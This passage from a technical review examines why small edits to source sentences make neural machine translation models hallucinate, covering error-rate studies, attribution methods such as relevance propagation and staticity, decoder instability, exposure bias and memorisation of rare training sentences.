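| Chinese to English | 1 million | Word | 6,666 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0.12% |
| Chinese to English | 10 million | Word | 8,461 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.11% |

In one case, Shi and colleagues deleted the first letter of the title "Maternal breastfeeding", and the model translated "aternal breastfeeding" as a Chinese phrase about raising funds for United Nations peacekeeping operations. A reader would hardly notice the missing letter, and "breastfeeding" was intact. Phrases like the model's output must be common in its training text.

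Unrelated outputs were extremely rare. Adding up the rows gives four from 69,925 character deletions, or about one in 17,500, and 22 from 22,593 word deletions, or about one in a thousand. Deleting a word was about 17 times as likely to produce unrelated text as deleting a character, a much larger difference than in the overall rates of severe errors. Most of the severe errors caused by missing characters were copies.

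The English sentences for the smaller model averaged only seven words, so deleting one word removed about a seventh of the text. Deleting one word from a 30-word sentence would leave the model with far more context.

Shi and colleagues found that deleting characters caused severe errors less often in translation from Chinese (0.05 and 0.007 per cent) than from English (0.12 and 0.11 per cent). They had expected Chinese sentences to be more fragile because a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English letter. Much of the difference comes from models copying source text into the translation. The models never copied Chinese text into English, but the English-to-Chinese models had been trained on examples that left English names untranslated on the Chinese side.

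Shi and colleagues tested that explanation by removing every training pair with English letters in its Chinese half, which left 831,941 of the million pairs. The retrained model no longer copied the source after a character deletion, and its overall translation quality hardly changed. It still made five severe errors, three with missing parts and two with unrelated text, compared with eight errors of these two kinds from the original model. The removed pairs therefore caused the copying but not most of the other severe errors.

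### Ten times more training data

Training on ten million pairs lowered the rate of severe errors per deletion in all four comparisons that Shi and colleagues made, but by widely varying amounts. The rate fell by almost half after word deletions from English but barely changed after word deletions from Chinese, where one more error by the model trained on ten million pairs would have given it the higher rate. The largest relative improvement was for Chinese character deletions, where severe errors fell from six to one.

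More training data also changed the kinds of errors the models made. English-to-Chinese models copied the source more often, with copies rising from 10 to 33 after character deletions and from 3 to 7 after word deletions. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the larger training set containing more untranslated names. Unrelated outputs became rarer in translation from English after both types of deletion, but in translation from Chinese they rose from 6 to 9 after word deletions, a slightly higher rate per deletion.

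Deleting a character from an English sentence lowered BLEU by 14 per cent in the smaller model and by 20 per cent in the larger one, although their rates of severe error were nearly equal. Shi and colleagues interpret such mismatches as a sign that severe errors are distinct from ordinary loss of quality. That may be right, but average BLEU can also fall because many translations change their wording slightly, which has little to do with failure.

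### The risk of a single edit

Most of these experiments suggest that one edit to an ordinary sentence causes a failure well below 1 per cent of the time. The rate is 0.09 per cent for the random sentences of Raunak and colleagues and 0.007 to 0.32 per cent for the deletions by Shi and colleagues. The 2018 percentages are compatible with similar rates. Assuming 300 insertions, they imply a rate per insertion of at least 0.44 per cent for the recurrent model with greedy search and at least 0.22 per cent with beam search. These are lower limits because failures cluster in certain sentences. If every token was inserted in all four positions, the limits would be about a quarter as high.

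The risk appears higher in the counts by Xu and colleagues, particularly for insertions. This could be because their insertions included rare tokens, their misspellings usually changed more than one word, and they used ordinary BLEU, which falls close to zero more easily than adjusted BLEU. It is impossible to tell how much each of these contributed, because the language pair, training data and choice of sentences also differed.

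The studies also differ in tokenization. Xu and colleagues used a model with byte pair encoding, which had to process the fragments that a misspelling produces. Shi and colleagues used character models, which did not. A direct test would train a character model and a byte pair model on the same data and make the same deletions for both. Such a test could also settle the question of position with little extra work. Shi and colleagues already tried every position in each sentence, but they report the errors for all positions together.

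## What happens inside the model when an edit derails it

To tell whether a model makes little use of the source sentence or uses it badly, which failure counts can't show, researchers estimate how much each source token and each token of the target prefix contributes to the next word. Xu and colleagues used such estimates to compare three hypotheses about what a model does when it hallucinates: it stops using the source and continues its own text, it relies on only a few source tokens, or it relies on the same source tokens at every step, whether few or many. The third hypothesis has the best evidence, though most of it comes from a single English-to-Chinese model.

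### Measuring what the model uses

The simplest tool is an attention map, a grid of the cross-attention weights with one row for each source token and one column for each step of the translation. The model already computes these weights, so the map needs no extra computation. But a source token's weight doesn't reliably measure its influence on the translation. A large weight on an encoder vector near zero adds almost nothing, and the encoder vector for the full stop may carry content from elsewhere in the sentence. The map also leaves out the target prefix, so it cannot show whether the source or the prefix has more influence.

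Layerwise relevance propagation covers both. It starts from the score of the most probable next token, treats that score as a total relevance of 1, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among the neurons that fed it. Leaving out a small bias term, the rule that Voita and colleagues chose is

R_i = Σ_j R_j × z_ij⁺ / Σ_k z_kj⁺

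where z_ij is the amount that neuron i adds to neuron j, and the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 0.6 and receives inputs of +3, +1 and −2. It passes back 0.45, 0.15 and 0, which again add up to 0.6.

The total relevance stays the same from the top of the network to the bottom. In each decoder layer, some of it passes to the encoder and on to the source tokens, while the rest ends up at the prefix tokens. The source and prefix shares therefore sum to one at every generation step.

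Voita and colleagues had to approximate attention and normalisation layers, which don't fit the method's simple rule. The method also ignores negative amounts, so a source token may get no credit for helping to rule out a wrong word. They tried giving positive and negative amounts equal weight, but the resulting patterns did not look reasonable.

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* proposes ALTI+, which works forwards through the model. In each layer, it splits an output vector into the parts that come from each input vector, and gives a larger share to parts that lie closer to the full output vector. Multiplying these shares through all the layers gives the contribution of every source and prefix token. The contributions sum to one, as in relevance propagation, but they are contributions to the decoder's final vector rather than to the score of one particular word.

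### Does the model stop using the source?

The main evidence for this hypothesis is the experiment described earlier in which Voita and colleagues forced a decoder to continue from an unrelated opening. They trained a Transformer on a million English-French sentence pairs and took the openings from the translations of other sentences in the same test set. An unrelated opening lowered the source contribution and changed how it was distributed across the source tokens. In ordinary translation, the contribution spreads over more source tokens until about two thirds of the sentence is complete, then narrows again. After an unrelated opening, it was widely spread throughout.

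How much the model relies on its prefix depends partly on training. In standard training the prefix is always correct, so the model is never trained to continue from a bad one. Minimum risk training avoids this problem by having the model produce complete translations and scoring them. Of the models Voita and colleagues compared, the one trained this way had the highest source contribution when given unrelated prefixes. Randomly replacing 10 per cent of the target words during training also raised the source contribution, while replacing source words lowered it.

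*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* reports a similar drop with ALTI+ after adding an unknown-word token to the prefix. It also offers a reason why attention to the end-of-sentence token, which closes every source sentence, may be a bad sign. In its account, this attention lets more information from the prefix reach the prediction. This is plausible because the decoder still has information about the prefix when cross-attention brings in little from the source.

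In both studies, the researchers damaged the prefix and left the source unchanged. Xu and colleagues edited the source instead, then applied relevance propagation to the 2,200 outputs their test had flagged. They compared each one with the same model's good translation of the unedited sentence, measuring the first 15 tokens of each output.

The model was still using the source when it wrote text unrelated to it. Its source contribution was about 0.1 higher in the hallucinations, and it should have been lower if the model had stopped using the source.

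The end-of-sentence token does not explain this extra contribution. It carries little information about the sentence's content, so the hypothesis could still hold if all the extra came from it, but its share of the source contribution was 10.8 per cent in the hallucinations and 11.2 per cent in the good translations. Both figures are more than three times the average for a token in these 30-token sentences, so heavy use of the end-of-sentence token is normal. Voita and colleagues also found that it contributed more than any other source token in ordinary English-to-French translation. They suggest that the last few tokens help the model track how far it is from the end, or identify the tone of the sentence.

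### Does it rely on a few source tokens?

This hypothesis began with attention maps. Lee and colleagues reported that hallucinating networks had recognisable patterns in the attention matrix and in measures of the decoder's stability. Voita and colleagues describe the attention pattern as one where nearly all the weight fell on uninformative tokens, such as punctuation and the end-of-sentence token. Raunak and colleagues linked this kind of attention to hallucinations on memorised sentences as well.

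These were observations on individual examples, many of them from recurrent networks. To test the idea on a larger scale, Xu and colleagues first calculated each source token's normalised contribution:

R̄(x_i) = (1/T) Σ_t n × R_t(x_i) / Σ_j R_t(x_j)

R_t(x_i) is the contribution of source token i at step t, n is the number of source tokens and T is the number of steps. The fraction is the token's share of the source contribution at that step, and multiplying by n makes the average token score 1. They then calculated the proportion of source tokens that scored above a threshold. A low proportion means that a few tokens make most of the source contribution.

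The results are standardised differences, meaning the gap between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Outputs that got stuck in repetitive loops were kept separate from fluent ones.

| Measure | Method | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportion of high-contribution tokens | Relevance propagation | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Proportion of high-contribution tokens | Attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 |
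| Staticity | Relevance propagation | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity | Attention weights | +1.92 | −1.10 |

Both repetitive and fluent hallucinations relied on fewer source tokens than good translations did, as measured by relevance propagation. Attention weights gave the same result for repetitive hallucinations, but suggested that fluent ones drew on more of the source than good translations did. This is a serious failing in a diagnostic tool, because fluent hallucinations are the kind most likely to mislead a reader.

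The differences of about one standard deviation are probably somewhat too large, because Xu and colleagues set the threshold separately for each measure, at whatever value gave the largest gap.

In good translations, the source words' contribution to the output was higher towards the end of the source sentence, while in hallucinations it was concentrated at the beginning. This is unsurprising for insertions, which were always made at the beginning, but the same thing happened with misspellings and wrongly capitalised words, which could be anywhere in the sentence.

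The model's apparent reliance on the opening words may result from how the sentences were selected. The researchers made random edits, then selected those that caused a hallucination. If early misspellings are more dangerous than late ones, as the insertion experiments suggest, the selected sentences would have had more damage near the beginning. The model might then have been relying mainly on the damaged words, rather than on the opening words wherever the damage was. Averaging the contributions by distance from the edit, as well as by position in the sentence, would show which explanation is right.

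A study of natural hallucinations by Tang and colleagues seems to contradict the hypothesis. They used integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes an empty input into the real one and adds up how strongly each token affects the output along the way. They classed 567 translations as hallucinations because human raters had scored them below 25 out of 100. For each step in generating a translation, they calculated the entropy of the source tokens' scores, which is low when a few tokens dominate and high when many contribute about equally. The entropy averaged 3.91 in the hallucinations and 3.51 in the 3,134 translations that scored above 85. On average, the model therefore spread its use of the source more widely when it hallucinated.

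The comparison is limited because a low rating doesn't prove that a translation is a hallucination, and because Tang and colleagues don't appear to have allowed for the higher entropy that longer sentences tend to have. Unlike the other studies of translation models described here, theirs also tested this point with an intervention. They continued training the Romanian-to-English model with an added penalty for high entropy, which pushed it to concentrate on fewer source tokens at each step. For comparison, they continued training another copy without the penalty.

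The two models were scored without reference translations, by translating their English output back into Romanian and measuring BLEU against the original sentence. On the sentences that had produced the worst translations, the model with the penalty scored 24.5 and the model without it scored 10.7. If relying on too few tokens at a given step caused the hallucinations, the penalty should have lowered the score. The penalty also raised the score on sentences that the original model had translated well, from 35.3 to 44.9, so its benefit was not specific to hallucinations.

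### Do the same tokens dominate at every step?

Normally, the source tokens that matter for the first word of a translation are mostly different from those that matter for the tenth. The last hypothesis is that in a hallucination, the pattern of which tokens matter stays the same from one step to the next. This could be true whether the pattern involves one token or twenty, and whether or not the source outweighs the prefix.

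Xu and colleagues call their measure of this *source contribution staticity* and calculate it as follows:

1. At each step, list the contributions of all the source tokens as a vector.
2. Divide the output into segments of k tokens, and average the vectors within each segment.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the averages of neighbouring segments. This is 1 if the source tokens contribute in the same proportions in both, and 0 if the two segments draw on entirely different tokens.
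4. Average these similarities over the whole output.

They repeat the calculation for k = 1, 2 and 3 and keep the highest result. The longer segments help detect loops. If an output alternates between two words, its contributions may alternate between two patterns, and comparing single steps would make the output look changeable. Averaging over pairs of steps gives the same vector each time, so the similarity is 1.

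In this example, the source is "dogs chase cats", the translation has three words, and k = 1. The table gives the shares of the source contribution from "dogs", "chase" and "cats", in that order. The total source contribution can be the same in every row, because cosine similarity depends only on proportions.

| Case | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Staticity | Words with a normalised contribution above 0.5 | Entropy at each step |
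|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good translation | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.26 | 3 of 3 | 0.64 |
| Fixed on "dogs" | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.00 | 1 of 3 | 0.64 |
| Fixed on "dogs chase" | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 | 0.94 |

For the good translation, the similarity between the first two steps is (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.17 / 0.66 = 0.26, and the next pair gives the same result. In the other two cases, the vector never changes, so the similarity is 1.

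In the experiment, staticity was higher in hallucinations than in good translations, by 3.16 standard deviations for repetitive outputs and 2.16 for fluent ones. These differences are two to three times those for the proportion of high-contribution tokens. The figure for fluent outputs is better evidence, because a model that keeps repeating the same words would presumably draw on the same source tokens each time. Staticity computed from attention was again misleading for the fluent outputs, at 1.10 standard deviations *below* that of the good translations.

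Xu and colleagues plot token contributions for the Republicans Abroad sentence. In the good translation, the tokens that contribute most change as the output progresses. In the hallucination about comments and administrators, the pattern is nearly the same at almost every step, even though the output moves from one idea to the next.

The invented example also suggests how the results on how many tokens the model uses could be reconciled. When the model is fixed on "dogs chase", the entropy at each step is higher than in the good translation, as Tang and colleagues found for their hallucinations. Yet fewer words make a large contribution over the whole output, as Xu and colleagues found for theirs. In a good translation, the model focuses on one or two tokens at a time but eventually uses nearly all of them. A hallucinating model could spread its focus more widely at every step and still never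 use most of the sentence. If so, the penalty that Tang and colleagues added may have helped by making the model focus on particular words at each step. Neither study reports both measures for the same outputs, so this remains a guess.

It is also unclear whether a static pattern causes a hallucination or results from it. If the decoder has begun a stock phrase that it can complete from the prefix alone, it no longer needs different source tokens for different words, so the tokens' contributions would probably stop changing even if something else had gone wrong first. Xu and colleagues measured the pattern in finished outputs and did not try to alter it. The pattern helped them detect natural hallucinations, but it could do that whether it was a cause or a symptom.

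### Why the results on source contribution disagree

Source contribution fell in the experiments with damaged prefixes and rose slightly in the one with damaged sources. The attribution method probably doesn't explain this difference. Voita and colleagues used relevance propagation with the same settings as Xu and colleagues but got the opposite result. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* used a different method and found a drop, as Voita and colleagues did.

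In both studies that found a drop, the researchers supplied part of the prefix. This forced opening conflicts with the source, and the model has to continue from words it would not have generated. The most probable next word may then be one that fits the opening, regardless of the source. When a model hallucinates without a forced opening, its prefix consists of words that were probable given the edited source, so the prefix may not conflict with the source.

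Xu and colleagues give much the same explanation, noting that forced outputs may differ from those a model produces on its own. The comparisons also differed, since Voita and colleagues compared unrelated openings with the openings of reference translations, while Xu and colleagues compared two outputs of the same model. Voita and colleagues found that the source contributes more when the prefix is the model's own output than when it comes from a reference. This makes the absolute levels of source contribution hard to compare between the studies, but it doesn't explain why one found a fall and the other a rise.

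The models also differed in language pair and training data. Voita and colleagues report that more training data raises the source contribution, and the English-to-Chinese model had learned from 18 times as many sentence pairs as the English-to-French one. A larger training set might make a model less likely to stop relying on the source. The cleanest test would be to use one model, edit the source of some sentences and the prefix of others, and apply both relevance propagation and ALTI+ to the results.

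Some writers describe models that hallucinate under perturbation as having weak or brittle source conditioning. This description is more accurate if it means that the model uses the source in a fixed way that doesn't help it choose the next word, since measurements by Xu and colleagues contradict the idea that the output no longer draws on the source. Contribution measures the source's share of the calculation, which can be large even when the source adds no new information. For example, if the encoder's vectors for the opening words push the decoder in the same direction at every step, the source contribution is high, but the prefix still determines how one word differs from the next.

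If the source supplies little information during a hallucination, replacing the edited source with an unrelated sentence partway through should affect the next words less than it would in a good translation. Relevance propagation cannot check this prediction. If the effect were just as large, the model would be using information from the source but processing it incorrectly.

### Damaged tokens in decoder-only models

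Prompted language models usually have no separate encoder. Two 2026 studies trace how damaged text affects such models, but neither tested translation.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, gave reasoning problems to four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swapped two letters within a word, or inserted a filler such as "um". With 10 per cent of the words affected, letter swaps lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on school mathematics problems from 84.5 to 56.9 per cent, while fillers left it at 84.0 per cent. Xu and colleagues found that insertions did more harm than misspellings in translation, but their insertions included rare tokens and punctuation, whereas "um" and "you know" are familiar phrases that a model can safely ignore.

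Misspelled words broke into unusual fragments, which drew attention away from the rest of the problem, most strongly in Qwen3.5-9B. When 30 per cent of the words had swapped letters, the damaged tokens received 53 per cent of that model's attention. In the other three models, they received between 17 and 30 per cent, no more than the proportion of words affected.

The amount of attention diverted to the fragments of misspelled words was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. Zhu and colleagues took problems that contained an irrelevant sentence and put misspellings either in that sentence or in the relevant text. Attention shifted to the fragments in both cases, but accuracy fell by 2.5 points when the misspellings were in the irrelevant sentence and by 21 points when they were in the relevant text. Making the model ignore the fragments by suppressing attention to tokens with unusual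 internal vectors lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by as much as 31 points, presumably because the model was using the fragments to work out the original words.

They then separated damage to the tokens' vectors from damage to the pattern of attention. While a model processed a misspelled problem, they replaced its attention scores, its token vectors or both with those from the correctly spelled version. The table shows how much of the lost accuracy each replacement recovered. A negative figure means accuracy fell further.

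| Model | Accuracy lost to misspellings (points) | Attention replaced | Token vectors replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | −41% | +56% | +71% |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | −25% | +25% | +54% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | −59% | −27% | +45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | −164% | +21% | −50% |

Each figure comes from only 100 mathematics problems, so the uncertainty is large, especially for Qwen3.5-9B, which had the least accuracy to recover. Even so, three of the four models did significantly worse when attention was directed to the right places but the tokens there were still damaged. Replacing both the attention and the tokens significantly restored accuracy in every model except Qwen3.5-9B.

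The same replacement in a translation model could help settle whether static contributions are a cause or a symptom. Researchers could give the decoder the edited source but impose the cross-attention weights from the unedited sentence, at least for edits that leave the number of tokens unchanged. If the translation recovered, the fault would lie in the attention weights; otherwise, the encoder's vectors would be the more likely cause. The results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that correcting only one of these may not be enough, but they come from models without an encoder and from problems where a single wrong digit makes the answer wrong.

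Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much six kinds of edit to Wikipedia passages changed the output of smaller models, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. In GPT-2, replacing 5 per cent of the characters changed 54 per cent of the output by edit distance, while replacing 5 per cent of the tokens changed 18 per cent.

These rates are not equivalent, because changing any letter damages the whole word. At 5 per cent per character, about 23 per cent of five-letter words would be damaged. To get a similar effect from token replacements, Chan and colleagues had to replace 30 per cent of the tokens, which changed 58 per cent of the output. Much of the apparent difference between the two kinds of edit therefore comes from the number of words they change.

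Chan and colleagues examined GPT-2's attention heads, the units that each compute their own attention weights. Some of them, called induction heads, attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. The more strongly a head behaved this way, the more its attention tended to spread out after each of the six kinds of edit.

Chan and colleagues also took the output of one attention head at a time from the model's run on the undamaged text and inserted it into the run on the damaged text. Heads that promote the token they attend to, and so help the model to copy, brought the predictions closest to normal. The correlation between a head's copying score and the recovery was 0.74 for replaced tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. It remained positive after they controlled for the head's layer and the size of its effect on the model, but they did not conclude that copying causes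 the recovery. The experiment requires both texts to have the same number of tokens, so they could not run it on misspellings, which usually split a word into more tokens.

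## Why a small edit can have so large an effect

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a small edit can cause a hallucination. The decoder may amplify small differences as it generates the translation. The model may have memorised the original sentence without learning to translate others like it. The edit may introduce a token that the model has barely learned. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same hallucination. Memorisation has the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes from one small model, and part of the result has another possible explanation.

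### A decoder that amplifies small differences

Lee and colleagues suspected that the decoder was unstable. An edit to the source slightly changes a recurrent decoder's running state, and later steps can shrink or enlarge the difference.

The usual measure of stability is an exponent, λ, for the rate at which two nearby states move apart:

d_t ≈ d_0 × e^(λt)

Here d_0 is the initial distance between the states and d_t is the distance after t steps. If d_0 is 0.01 and λ is 0.2, the distance after 20 steps is about 0.55. If λ is −0.2, it is less than 0.0002. Mathematicians call a system chaotic when small differences keep growing, as in the first example, but the state stays within bounds.

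The patterns that Lee and colleagues found in the decoder's stability measures could come from instability, or from a decoder that was already failing for another reason. Their changes to training are a better test of whether instability causes hallucinations, because if it does, a steadier decoder should hallucinate less.

One of the changes described in *Hallucination* was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. Lee and colleagues used it at a rate of 0.1 in all feed-forward layers. Another was an L2 penalty, which keeps weights small by adding their squares to the quantity that training minimises. They multiplied the penalty by 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ and applied it to the recurrent weights, to the token vectors or to all weights. Smaller recurrent weights should reduce how much a difference grows from step to step, while smaller token vectors should limit the initial change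 in the state caused by an inserted token. They also tied the decoder's initial state to the last step of the encoder, so that the decoder began with information about the source.

*Hallucination* gives no separate figures for these versions. Raunak and colleagues describe the attempts to build a remedy on decoder stability as inconclusive.

Lee and colleagues also replaced the network's recurrent cells with a "chaos-free" design. Its state follows the rule

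h_t = θ_t × tanh(h_{t−1}) + η_t × tanh(W v_t)

where h_t is the state, v_t is the input, W is a matrix of weights, and θ_t and η_t are gates with values between 0 and 1. The function tanh never makes a number larger in size, and θ_t makes it smaller still. Without input, every state therefore shrinks towards zero, and two slightly different states end up in the same place. If chaos inside the cell caused hallucinations, this model should have produced fewer of them. It produced significantly more.

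That is fairly strong evidence against chaos in the recurrent cell as the main cause. It isn't conclusive, because a cell whose state fades may also be worse at translating, and *Hallucination* gives no translation score for the model. Chaos is also a poor explanation for repetitive hallucinations, since a decoder that keeps returning to the same phrase has settled into a cycle rather than behaving chaotically.

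### Amplification through the words already written

Even with a chaos-free cell, the decoder can amplify a small change because it feeds each word it produces into the next step. Suppose the two most likely opening words have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. If an edit lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, their order reverses and greedy search picks a different word. The decoder then predicts every later word from a different target prefix.

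Transformers have no running state, but they have this loop, so instability in the wider sense could affect them as well.

The loop is closely related to exposure bias, which arises because a model trains only on correct prefixes and never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift*, tested this on models translating kinds of text absent from their training data. Two native German speakers judged translations for fluency and adequacy, making 3,600 annotations across 12 configurations. Minimum risk training reduced the hallucinations. This result supports exposure bias as a reason why errors accumulate, but Wang and Sennrich did not edit the source sentences, so it does not show whether exposure bias matters after a small edit.

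Amplification explains why reversing a near-tie between two words can change much of a translation's wording, but not why the new wording has nothing to do with the source. Near-ties are common in translation, and the alternative word is usually acceptable. For example, a translation that opens with "but" can be as good as one that opens with "however".

*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* tested what different parts of a Transformer contribute to translation. It traced natural hallucinations mostly to poor source token vectors and vulnerable cross-attention, rather than to the decoder's processing of the prefix. The study excluded hallucinations under perturbation, so the same may not hold for them. If it does, the decoder amplifies a fault that begins in how the model processes the source.

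### Training on edited sentences

In 2018, Lee and colleagues added a perturbed copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set but left the architecture unchanged. The resulting model hallucinated least of all the versions they tried. In their abstract, they name data augmentation as the technique that significantly reduced hallucinations. According to *Hallucination*, it helped mainly against perturbations with the types of token and the positions used in training.

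The benefit did not extend to unfamiliar edits, which suggests that the model learned to ignore particular kinds of edits rather than making its decoder steadier in general. Adversarial training, which adds edits chosen to disrupt the translation, works on a similar principle.

The experiment cannot distinguish between the other proposed causes. A perturbed copy gives the model a second source sentence for the same translation, which could make a memorised translation easier to recover after an edit. It also puts the inserted tokens into many new contexts, which makes rare tokens less rare. Either effect would help most with the edits used in training. To tell them apart, researchers could insert rare tokens into one half of the training sentences and test those tokens on the other half. If the improvement were just as large there, better knowledge of the tokens would explain it.

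### Why a model memorises

Raunak and colleagues looked for the cause in the sentence instead of the edit. They hypothesised that the sentences a model has memorised are the most likely to produce hallucinations when perturbed. They based this on the long-tail theory of Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist who asked why successful models memorise individual examples.

In Feldman's theory, data contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Suppose 1,000 rare kinds of sentence each make up one sentence in 100,000, and so 1 per cent of all text together. In a random training set of 100,000 sentences, about 370 of these kinds appear exactly once. A model can learn each of them only by memorising its single example, and otherwise will do badly on the 0.37 per cent of new text they make up. Some of the other sentences that appear only once are mistakes or oddities with no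 useful pattern to learn. The model can't distinguish these from the useful examples, so the best policy may be to memorise both.

Memorisation may explain why a small edit could cause a hallucination. When a sentence resembles many others in the training set, adding a word to it produces something close to one of them. When a sentence is the only one of its kind, the model has learned to translate only that exact input, and a slightly different input may produce almost any output. Raunak and colleagues tested the link between memorisation and hallucination, but not this mechanism.

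They measured memorisation with a method that Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang had developed for classification. For training example i, the memorisation value is

mem(i) = E[M | i in training] − E[M | i left out]

M is a score for how closely the model's output matches the reference, and E is the average over several models. If the models trained on a sentence pair average 0.95 and the others average 0.30, the memorisation value is 0.65. The value is near zero for an easy sentence, which scores well either way, and for a sentence that the model fails to learn even when it is in the training set.

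### The memorisation experiment

Raunak and colleagues trained ten Transformers, each on a random selection of about 101,000 of the 160,000 German-English pairs. On average, a pair was missing from between three and four training sets. They excluded pairs missing from fewer than two of these sets. To compare the 100 remaining pairs that had the highest memorisation values with 100 random others, they inserted 30 common words, one at a time, at the start of each German sentence.

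They repeated the comparison with three versions of M: chrF (which measures the overlap of short character sequences), BLEU, and an exact match with the reference. The last two columns below assume that all 100 memorised sentences passed the quality threshold, which gives 3,000 insertions per group.

| Measure of memorisation | Memorised sentences that failed | Random sentences that failed | Hallucinations in memorised group | Failures per insertion | Failing sentences expected if failures were independent |
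|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 | 431 | 14% | 99 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 | 180 | 6% | 84 |
| Exact match | 8 | 4 | 30 | 1% | 26 |

The contrast with chrF or BLEU is far too large to be chance. The difference between 8 and 4 could easily be.

In all three groups, failures were concentrated in particular sentences, as the last column shows, so which word was inserted evidently mattered less than which sentence it preceded. But about half of the most memorised sentences, as measured by chrF, did not fail with any of the 30 words, so a high memorisation value does not by itself make a sentence fragile.

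Two further checks support the link between memorisation and hallucination. The number of hallucinations kept rising as Raunak and colleagues raised the minimum memorisation value of the sampled sentences from 0 to 0.9. Memorised sentences also still produced more hallucinations than random ones when they used only pairs that more of the ten models had left out of training. They needed the second check because some of the original memorisation estimates compared eight models with only two, and an average of two translations is unreliable.

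Raunak and colleagues also examined cross-attention in the decoder's last layer. Its average entropy was 1.85 for memorised sentences and 2.70 for random ones, so attention was concentrated on fewer source tokens in the memorised sentences. The last source token received 35 per cent of the attention in memorised sentences and 25 per cent in random ones. They take this as further evidence of the link between memorisation and hallucination, because earlier work had found similar attention in hallucinations. It could mean that the model recognises a memorised sentence from a few tokens and then reproduces the stored translation. If so, changing those tokens would be enough to make it fail.

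However, entropy also depends on length. A sentence of eight tokens can't have an attention entropy above 2.08, using natural logarithms, even if the model attends equally to all of them. One of the memorised sentences that Raunak and colleagues print is that short, counting words and punctuation marks. They don't report the average lengths of the two groups, so some of the difference in entropy may come from length rather than memorisation. Attention weights are also an uncertain guide to which parts of the input a model uses.

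### Were the new translations really worse?

The experiment has a possible flaw that Raunak and colleagues don't discuss. The hallucination test compares the translation after the edit with the one before it. If the first translation is a loose one the model memorised, an edit that stops the model from reproducing it may lead to a more literal translation. The test would count that as a hallucination even if the new translation were better. This objection is an inference from the method, and Raunak and colleagues print none of the 431 outputs that would confirm or refute it.

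One of their most memorised examples shows how it could happen. The German source is "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", a sound of enjoying food, and the English reference is "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". If an inserted word made the model write "yum, yum, yum, yum" instead, the commas and the full stop would match, but no pair of neighbouring tokens would. Adjusted BLEU without smoothing would therefore be zero, and a reasonable translation would be counted as a hallucination.

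The selection method makes such cases more likely. Since chrF can't exceed 1, models that had never seen a pair can have averaged at most 1 − mem(i) on it, which is 0.06 for "mjam", with its memorisation value of 0.94. The pairs with the highest values therefore have references very unlike what a model would otherwise write. Some of those references will be unusual translations of sentences that models that hadn't seen the pair translated well.

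But a low score for the other models can also mean that they translated badly, and two of the printed examples suggest they did. In one, the German means "woman: they insisted that I was lying", and the reference omits only the speaker label. This example's value of 0.82 means that the models trained without it averaged at most 0.18. A literal translation would have scored well above that, because most of its words would have matched the reference. The other example is a line of arithmetic, 2 × 2 = 4, 8, 16, 32. Copying the numbers would have been enough for a high score, but the models trained without it averaged at most 0.35. If an edit makes a model translate these sentences as though it had not been trained on them, the result is probably a bad translation.

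We would expect the weaker result for exact match if the objection were partly right. Exact match treats a missing comma and a completely different sentence alike, so it doesn't favour pairs with unusual references. When Raunak and colleagues selected sentences this way, most of the extra hallucinations disappeared. They instead attribute this to exact match being a coarser measure of memorisation. It probably produces many ties at the top of the ranking, so the 100 chosen sentences may have been less strongly memorised.

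The objection probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 51 sentences and 1, but it could explain a good part of it. Bilingual readers could settle this by judging the 431 outputs against the German. Researchers could also use the ten existing models to compare how the same sentence, once perturbed, is translated by models trained with and without it, provided that both translate the unedited version acceptably. If memorisation is the cause, only the models trained on the sentence should be fragile. Comparing a sentence with itself would also remove any effect of length or odd syntax, which the comparison with random sentences does not.

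### Memorised sentences and memorised translations

Memorising a particular source sentence can't explain every hallucination under perturbation, since Lee and colleagues drew their sentences from a test set, which their model had presumably never seen. Under long-tail theory, the translation of a new sentence of a rare kind may depend on the one memorised example that resembles it, and may be just as fragile for the same reason. Raunak and colleagues tested only training sentences, and they leave the connection between memorised sentences and unfamiliar kinds of text for later work.

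A model can also memorise a translation without tying it closely to its source. Xu's doctoral dissertation, *Stronger Inductive Biases for Sample-Efficient and Controllable Neural Machine Translation* (2023), looked for this in the training data of a German-to-English model. Xu searched for training pairs whose English side resembled the model's natural hallucinations. The search gave 200 pairs related to repetitive hallucinations and 200 related to fluent ones, which Xu compared with 200 random pairs.

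When predicting the correct translations of these pairs, the model relied on fewer source tokens than for the random pairs, by 0.96 standard deviations for the repetitive group and 0.90 for the fluent one. The same tokens also tended to dominate from step to step, and staticity, which measures this, was higher by 1.38 and 1.16 standard deviations. The model showed the same pattern when it hallucinated. Xu concludes that the model had memorised the target sequences while ignoring much of the source, and offers this as an explanation for hallucinations on both edited and unedited sentences.

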